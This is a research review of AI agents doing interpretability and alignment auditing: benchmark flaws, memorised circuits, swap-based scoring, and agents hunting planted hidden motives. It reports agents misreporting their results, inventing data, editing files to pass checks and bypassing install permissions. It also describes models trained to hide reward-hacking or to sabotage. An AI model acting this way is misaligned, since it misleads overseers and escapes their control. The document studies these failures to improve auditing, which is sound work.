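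The entity-tracking circuit has a bigger problem with its largest group, 40 "value fetcher" heads that are supposed to attend to the object in the box the prompt asks about and copy it to the output. The researchers tested each head on 500 examples, and only 12 of the 40 attended most strongly to the correct object more than half the time. Head 24.5 did so in 17% of the examples, and in 66% its output pointed to one of the wrong objects when read through the logit lens.

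A third test was more favorable to the label. If a head were suppressing the right answer, replacing its output with one from another prompt should make that answer more likely. This happened in at most 18% of the examples for any head, so few of the heads seem to work against the answer regularly. But a head with no effect would also pass this test, so passing doesn't show that a head helps. The label may be accurate for the group as a whole but wrong for many of the heads in it, and Haklay and colleagues' test evaluates each head separately.

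The published list puts head 11.23 in three of the four entity-tracking groups, so a system that assigns each head to a single group can't fully agree with it.

Errors like these don't obviously favour either the agent or the one-shot version. But they limit how high a perfect explainer could score, and they are most likely to hide the agent's advantage when its experiments reveal something the experts missed.

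### A right answer can come from a bad investigation

The scores also don't measure how a system reached its answer. If the one-shot version guesses the same role for head 9.9 from ten prompts, the agent scores no higher for having tested the head with companies and with three people. Haklay and colleagues see this ability to test and revise as the agent's main advantage, but their own evaluation could not reward it.

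The opposite case, in which an agent agrees with the literature despite its own evidence, is more worrying. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) asked a research agent to replicate the indirect-object result. The agent reported that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. But when its code measured the circuit alone, the circuit reproduced −4.2% of the full model's preference for the right name, which means that on average it slightly preferred the wrong one. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent was repeating what it remembered of the published work. The replication would have counted as a success if it had been judged only by whether its conclusion matched the literature.

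They caught the error with an evaluator, MechEvalAgent, that reads a project's plan and report, reruns the code and checks whether the results support the claims. When they took away its access to the code, or just its ability to run it, its agreement with human experts fell from above 80% to about 45%. These figures are somewhat rough, because the experts were three of the researchers and only one of them reviewed each project. Still, judging the −4.2% only required looking at the number.

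### Reciting the circuit from memory

An agent can also agree with a published circuit because it has read the publication. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 what it knew about the indirect-object circuit, without web access or experiments, it named the paper and listed heads by number. The part of the answer that they published gives the right role for 16 of the 18 heads, leaves out the two negative name movers and wrongly adds two heads to the duplicate-token group. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled much of the circuit, although it got one of the two S-inhibition heads it named wrong and credited the work to Anthropic. (Wang and colleagues worked at Redwood Research.)

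Claude could recite most of the published findings, but this would have been easy to miss. During the investigations, it never said that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the paper's terms, though a one-shot explanation of head 9.9 called it a "name mover". Neither system reproduced the findings perfectly. Original wording and a few mistakes are therefore poor evidence that an agent worked something out for itself.

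For entity tracking, Claude repeatedly said that it didn't know the circuit, but it guessed a procedure broadly like the one the paper had found: link each object to its box, find the box in the question, go back to where that box was mentioned, and copy the object. It got the location wrong, placing retrieval in layers 8 to 11, when the published value fetchers are in layers 14 to 29. But Claude didn't have to locate heads in the main experiment. It was given a particular head and some results, and if it could already guess the likely roles, a few results could be enough to pick one.

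Such guesses are easier because only a few behaviours have well-documented circuits, and those circuits reuse the same parts. Five of the six circuits here contain heads that copy a name, letter, colour or object to the output. A researcher studying an unfamiliar behaviour would have no list of likely parts, so success on these tasks may overstate how useful an agent would be for that research.

### What happens when the evidence is noise

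To find out whether Claude was using its results or its memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results. For each tool, they shuffled the values in the output and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original result} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled result}.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the systems receive the true results, and at $\alpha = 1$ they receive only noise. The researchers tried seven values of $\alpha$ on the GPT-2 version of the task, three times each. If Claude were only reciting, its accuracy should barely change as $\alpha$ increases. The accuracy of both systems hardly fell until $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7, then fell substantially.

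The flat part doesn't have to come from memory, because the signal can survive a lot of this noise. Suppose the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9, and shuffling the whole vocabulary moves that 0.9 to an irrelevant word such as "gravel". At $\alpha = 0.7$, Claude would see about 0.27 for "Mary" and 0.63 for "gravel". On the next prompt, it would see the same probabilities for that prompt's recipient and a different irrelevant word. Only the recipient shows up consistently across prompts, so a careful reader could ignore the other words. The name disappears only as $\alpha$ approaches 1. Haklay and colleagues accept both memory and the surviving signal as possible explanations.

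The drop at high noise is more informative because it shows that the systems don't just write down a remembered role regardless of the data, so memory alone can't explain their scores. But memory may still contribute to the normal scores. In a normal run, memory and evidence support the same answer, so the agent could get it from either. At $\alpha = 1$ they conflict, and the system prompt includes an instruction to base conclusions only on actual results. An agent that follows this instruction would score badly on noise even if memory had helped it a lot on real data.

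A cleaner test would give the agent real results from a different head, labeled "head 9.9". The agent would be using the evidence if it described the other head's role, and relying on memory if it described a name mover. Hiding the layer and head numbers would also help, because the agent's instructions currently include them. Neither change would prevent informed guessing.

### Swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a score that doesn't require a published explanation. It is based on the idea that if two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should change the model's behavior very little.

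An attention head has two parts that can be swapped separately. Its query and key weights (KQ) determine which tokens it attends to, and its value and output weights (OV) determine what it writes to the residual stream. After each swap, the researchers compare the model's new next-token probabilities $Q$ with the original ones $P$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q).$$

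With base-2 logarithms, as here, this is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The distance between two heads is the average of the square roots for the two swaps, measured over 40 examples of the task:

$$\mathrm{dist}(h_1, h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}}\Big).$$

In an invented example, the model can only answer "Mary" or "John" and normally gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Swapping the KQ weights of two heads changes these to 0.7 and 0.3, while swapping their OV weights changes them to 0.4 and 0.6. The square roots of the Jensen-Shannon divergences from the original probabilities, measured in bits, are about 0.10 and 0.35, and the distance is their average, about 0.23. Most of it comes from the OV swap, which suggests that the heads attend to similar positions but write different information.

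The researchers then judge a grouping by its silhouette score, as Arora and colleagues did for ADAG's clusters. If $a$ is a head's average distance to the other heads in its group and $b$ is its average distance to those in the nearest other group, the head's score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a, b)}.$$

Suppose heads A and B are 0.1 apart, C and D are 0.1 apart, and every other distance is 0.4. If the groups are {A, B} and {C, D}, head A has $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.4$, so it scores 0.75. If the groups are {A, C} and {B, D}, it has $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.25$, so it scores −0.375. The score for the whole grouping is the average over all heads.

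Haklay and colleagues compared the published groups with those from the two systems and with random groups of similar sizes. The table gives the average and variation across runs for the agent and the one-shot version.

| Task | Random | Experts | Agent | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 ± 0.09 | −0.08 ± 0.13 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 ± 0.10 | 0.00 ± 0.08 |
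| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 ± 0.17 | 0.00 ± 0.10 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 ± 0.07 | 0.02 ± 0.05 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 ± 0.02 | −0.09 ± 0.02 |

Greater-than is missing, presumably because all eight of its heads belong to one published group and there is no other group to compare them with.

Both systems did better than chance on every task, so their groups reflect real properties of the heads. The experts did better than both systems on four tasks and about equally well on coloured objects. The agent scored higher than the one-shot version on the two indirect-object tasks and slightly lower on the other three. The score doesn't use the published labels, so they can't explain why the two systems had similar results overall. This makes it more likely that the agent's extra experiments added little to the grouping.

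### What the swap score can and can't measure

The researchers checked the new silhouette score against the older measure by testing whether, across runs, groupings with higher silhouette scores also agreed more with the published groups. On the GPT-2 indirect-object task, the rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.74, which means about 87% of pairs of runs were in the same order on both scores. The correlation was between 0.32 and 0.51 on three other tasks, but only 0.03 on the Pythia version.

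The Pythia result may arise because four of the model's seven published groups contain a single head, and by the usual convention a head alone in its group scores 0 whatever it does. The check is also somewhat circular, because it validates the score against the labels that the score is meant to replace. Still, the expert groups score well above random ones, which suggests that the experts and the swaps are both picking up real similarities. This makes the doubts about individual labels less alarming than they might seem, since a group can still be meaningful with a few wrong members.

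The score has other limits:

- It covers attention heads only. In the greater-than circuit, the comparison itself happens in four MLP layers, which the method can't assess.
- It judges groups, not explanations. If an agent put all the name movers together and described them as heads that detect verbs, its silhouette score would be perfect for that group.
- A small distance can have more than one cause. If neither of two heads affects the output much, swapping them changes little even if they have nothing in common. A backup head could look similar to many others for the same reason.
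- A large distance is ambiguous too. Heads in different layers read different versions of the residual stream, so two heads might do the same job and still fail when they exchange weights.

Results also vary a lot from run to run. On acronyms, the agent averaged −0.02, but its best run scored 0.30, almost twice the experts' score. The one-shot version's best run also scored 0.30. With only eight heads to sort, some runs will do well by luck. Because of this variation, Haklay and colleagues recommend running a system several times and keeping the grouping with the best silhouette score. They call the method a proof of concept and don't claim that it solves the problems they found.

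### Newer models and newer tests

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the six tasks with newer models. A higher score from a newer model would be hard to interpret, because its training data probably includes the same papers, as well as Haklay and colleagues' tables of heads and roles.

The work on HyVE is the closest to a follow-up. Khan and colleagues cite memorisation as a reason for using circuits with known ground truth. For their test on an ordinary model, they chose the arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B partly because its description appeared after the reported training cutoffs of the three proprietary models they used. That rules out most recall, and guessing evidently wasn't enough either, since Gemini got most of the components wrong. But this protection ends once newer models are trained on the paper, and Khan and colleagues say memorisation remains a concern for natural circuits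 in general.

Another option is to grade an agent's predictions. In an evaluation from Anthropic, an agent reads a transcript of a model behaving in some notable way, then estimates the probability that a particular edit to the prompt would change that behaviour. The researchers get the right answer by running the edit, so they don't have to treat anyone's written explanation as the truth. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 predicted no better with interpretability tools than without them. This result may reflect the questions as much as the tools, because a strong model can often predict the effect of an edit just by reading the prompt.

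Researchers could use the same approach for circuits, with questions that are harder to answer from the published text. They could ask an agent that has studied head 9.9 how far the probability of "Mary" will fall if heads 9.9 and 9.6 are removed together, or what will happen on a prompt about two companies. Remembering a paper would help the agent only if the paper reported that experiment. An agent that correctly described head 24.5 as pointing to the wrong object would gain points for it, regardless of the published label.

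## What happens when agents run whole investigations?

HyVE and the agents in SAEScientist-Bench received narrow assignments, such as explaining one attention head or finding the feature for cats. In a whole investigation, a person supplies only a broad question, such as whether a model has a hidden goal, and the agent decides what to study. There is usually no published label to compare its answer with, so researchers have rerun agents' code to see whether the conclusions hold, or planted a trait in a model to see whether an agent can find it.

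### Scribe, an agent with a notebook

*You and Your Research Agent*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes Scribe, an agent the company uses to run experiments. Goodfire distinguishes "experimenter" agents like Scribe from "developer" agents, which write software and can run tests to check whether it works. An experimenter agent has no equivalent test for deciding whether its conclusion is right or when to stop looking.

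Scribe works in a Jupyter notebook, a document that combines code, results and notes and keeps loaded models in memory. It runs one block of code at a time and gets back the output, including errors and images. If a script fails just after loading a large model, the agent has to rerun the whole script, but in a notebook it can fix and rerun only the block that failed. The notebook also gives people a record to review. The drawback is security, because some agents found they could install software through the notebook when permission settings had stopped them from installing it.

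In one test, Goodfire gave Scribe a genomics model called Evo 2, an SAE and the genome of *E. coli*, and asked for interesting features. Scribe found several, including one active on regions containing ribosomal RNA. Researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already reported this feature in their paper on Evo 2. The match is encouraging, but Goodfire doesn't discuss whether the training data of Scribe's underlying language model might have included information about the paper. In other tests, Scribe steered an image generator using the difference between its activations for smiling and frowning faces, and searched for the neurons that let GPT-2 recite the digits of pi.

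Goodfire also reports that its agents are too optimistic. An agent that couldn't download a dataset might invent the data and plot the trend it expected. Agents described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal", or emphasised the one input in a hundred that gave a positive result. They also accepted perfect accuracy that was due to a bug. Goodfire's main remedy is a second agent that criticises the work during or after the experiment. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written.

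This is a company's account of its own tool. Goodfire chose the examples and gives no success rate or cost per experiment. The list of failures is probably more reliable than the list of successes, since Goodfire has little reason to exaggerate its failures.

### An agent that checks the code

Bai and colleagues built their research agent on Scribe, so their results supply some of the missing numbers. They ran MechEvalAgent, the evaluator that caught the unsupported conclusion about the indirect-object circuit, on 30 projects: ten replications of published work by the research agent, ten investigations of open questions by the same agent, and ten projects by human researchers. Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check, such as whether the evidence justified the conclusion. The human projects had similar problems, so these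 figures don't measure agents alone.

Some of the errors were serious. In a project on how models handle unanswerable questions, removing the supposedly important circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. The human reviewer had noted only that the justification was insufficient. In a project on acronyms, the research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without saying that it had measured its circuit on only the first 20 examples. MechEvalAgent got 0.72 on the full dataset, so this error made the circuit look worse, and not all the errors inflated the results.

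MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers found, plus 51 that they missed. The 51 may overstate its advantage, because Bai and colleagues ran it three times and counted a check as failed if any run failed it, and because many of its disagreements with the reviewers were about repeated code. Most of the 20 problems that only the reviewers found required judgement about scope or interpretation. For instance, one report presented a neuron's effect as an average over several tasks when it came from translation alone.

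The evaluator, MechEvalAgent, needed supervision too. In early runs, it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, despite being told not to. After the researchers restricted its access to the files, it still occasionally changed code that it was supposed to rerun exactly. It usually needed less than 30 minutes to evaluate an agent's project and about an hour for a human's, while the reviewers took an average of 2.2 hours per project.

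### Finding a planted motive

Rerunning an agent's code can expose a false claim, but it can't show that the agent missed the most important fact about a model. Researchers can test for that by planting a trait in the model and checking whether the agent finds it. In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced an investigator that could chat with a model, search its training data and use interpretability tools.

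The model the agent investigated was secretly motivated to exploit errors in its reward model, the system that scores answers during training. Researchers first trained it on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study of 52 such errors, then trained it to act on 47 of them and conceal this. As a result, it had dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. To succeed, the agent had to find the motive behind them.

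In one run, the investigator used interpretability tools to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it. But it found the underlying motive in only 13% of runs, and many of the failures came from sticking to an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Much of this gain could come from the extra attempts. If each run has an independent 13% chance of success, at least one of four runs will succeed about 43% of the time. Anthropic also used the same test while developing the agent, so the results may be too favourable.

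Anthropic found that interpretability tools and training-data search were key to success, but later work casts doubt on what the SAE contributed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 2025 agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the invented documents and failed with one trained without them. The SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for those documents, which would be little help to an auditor without the relevant training data.

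### Reading activations as text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a different tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). It consists of two modified copies of the target model. The first turns an activation vector $h$ into a written description $z$, and the second, $R$, tries to rebuild the vector from the description. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert_2^2,$$

so the description has to carry information about the activation. It can still include false details. In one case, an NLA described text that mentioned a white jacket when the real text did not.

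The researchers repeated the audit with an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, this time training the NLA and the SAE only on generic text. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), without access to the target's training data, the agent found the motive in 12% to 15% of runs with the NLA and less than 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the test. Their features revealed particular habits, such as including chocolate in recipes, but not what connected them. In a typical successful run, the agent prompted the target to show one of the habits, then read NLA descriptions of it as a known reward-model bias.

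This is the clearest evidence that internal access can help an agent with an open question, but it has limits. The part of the NLA that writes descriptions began as a copy of the target, so it already contained what the target had learned about the invented study. Its descriptions may have drawn on that knowledge as well as on the activation. The result also depended on the layer, since descriptions from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the motive.

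Agents did well without the NLA when they could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they mostly searched data from the later stages. A person who suspected the pretraining data could have redirected them.

### Do internal tools help with other hidden traits?

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 sets of tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and had been trained not to confess to it. The investigator, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote 25,000 tokens, not counting tool output, and then submitted up to ten guesses. One correct guess was enough to succeed.

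With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best addition was a helper model that wrote varied text fragments for the target to continue, which raised the success rate to 58.0% without access to the target's internals. Tools that used those internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest type of model, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

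An SAE did make a large difference for one model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The SAE's features related to regulation and governance suggested a topic to ask about. The table shows how often the agent identified the behaviour with different tools. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations. In prefilling, the agent supplies the first words of the target's answer, and here a helper model writes many versions of these words.

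| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successes in 16 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| SAE features | 8 |
| Activation oracle | 14 |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 15 |
| Text continuation with a helper model | 15 |

The SAE therefore gave the agent a useful lead, but two methods without internal access worked nearly every time. Agents also failed to follow up on good leads. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. The SAE showed features for the formats used in competitive programming, but agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, in which a tool reveals relevant evidence without improving the agent's conclusion. The agents in SAEScientist-Bench that measured the right feature and then chose another had a similar problem.

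### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Planted traits may also be unusually easy for internal tools to detect. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used a pipeline called CHIVE to study unexpected behaviour in models without planted traits. A language model screens another model's answers for odd behaviour. An agent then edits the prompt 5 to 15 times and measures how often the behaviour recurs.

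In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function with parameters named "max" and "min", apparently because of those names. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b". An investigation like this costs about $1 to $2 with Claude Opus, or less than a tenth of that with a cheaper model, and requires no access to the target model's internals.

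The researchers used these experiments for the prediction test described earlier, in which SAEs, NLAs and activation oracles didn't help an agent predict the effect of an edit. These interpretability tools often revealed both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. The causal link was explicit in the NLA descriptions for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

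Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the results differ from those for planted traits because a planted motive can appear in the activations as a concept missing from the prompt, while the cause of ordinary behaviour is usually already in the prompt and the agent needs to know which part matters. The agents could only read activations, so the test doesn't show whether steering or patching would have helped. The researchers excluded interventions because intervening would have come too close to running the experiment the agent was supposed to predict.

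### A proposal for expert-guided repair

*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, University of Oxford, January 2026) proposes going from explanation to repair. The paper is a research agenda that sets out eight research questions and planned experiments but presents no finished system.

In Barez's main example, a doctor asks why a model suggested a diagnosis. The system explains in medical terms which internal associations led to the diagnosis, and the doctor points out a mistaken assumption. An agent then locates the responsible features or circuit, compares several ways to edit the model, permanently applies the one with the fewest side effects, and checks the result. Barez would judge explanations by whether they help experts catch errors, not by whether they make the model seem trustworthy.

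That is a sensible standard, but the plan depends on steps that are difficult for current agents. In SAEScientist-Bench, for example, agents were much more reliable at finding features that detected a concept than features that controlled the output. The expert could also be wrong. In another of Barez's examples, a patient has a cough and feels breathless after a long flight. The system is supposed to correct a model that suggests a lung infection and overlooks jet lag. But these symptoms can also indicate a blood clot in the lung, so a permanent edit in favour of jet lag could be dangerous.

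### What a person still decides

A person still chooses the question, and the question can reveal part of the answer. AuditBench's agent was told that each model had a hidden behaviour. In a real audit there may be nothing to find, so the agent also has to avoid false alarms. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two benign ones. But the sample was small, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

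Someone also has to judge whether a finding is new, obvious or a mistake. Goodfire notes that researchers often rely on knowledge the agent doesn't have, such as conversations with colleagues or ideas that failed months ago. It can help to check whether a model could guess the finding without internal access. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a behaviour, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The NLA's suggestions may still have been right, but a person shouldn't treat them as discoveries that required internal access.

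Deciding when there is enough evidence is harder to delegate, because an overly optimistic agent will stop too soon. Goodfire suggests running several agents on the same question and treating agreement as replication. This helps with random errors, but agents based on the same model may make the same mistakes. For claims about why a model did something, Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating the output of tools that read activations as suggestive until someone has tested the claim with an intervention.

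These decisions take time, and Goodfire calls human verification the main bottleneck. Reviewing each of Bai and colleagues' 30 projects once took about 66 hours of expert time, or 2.2 hours per project. Another agent in Anthropic's 2025 work searched for worrying behaviour through hundreds of parallel conversations. It uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many transcripts it produced.
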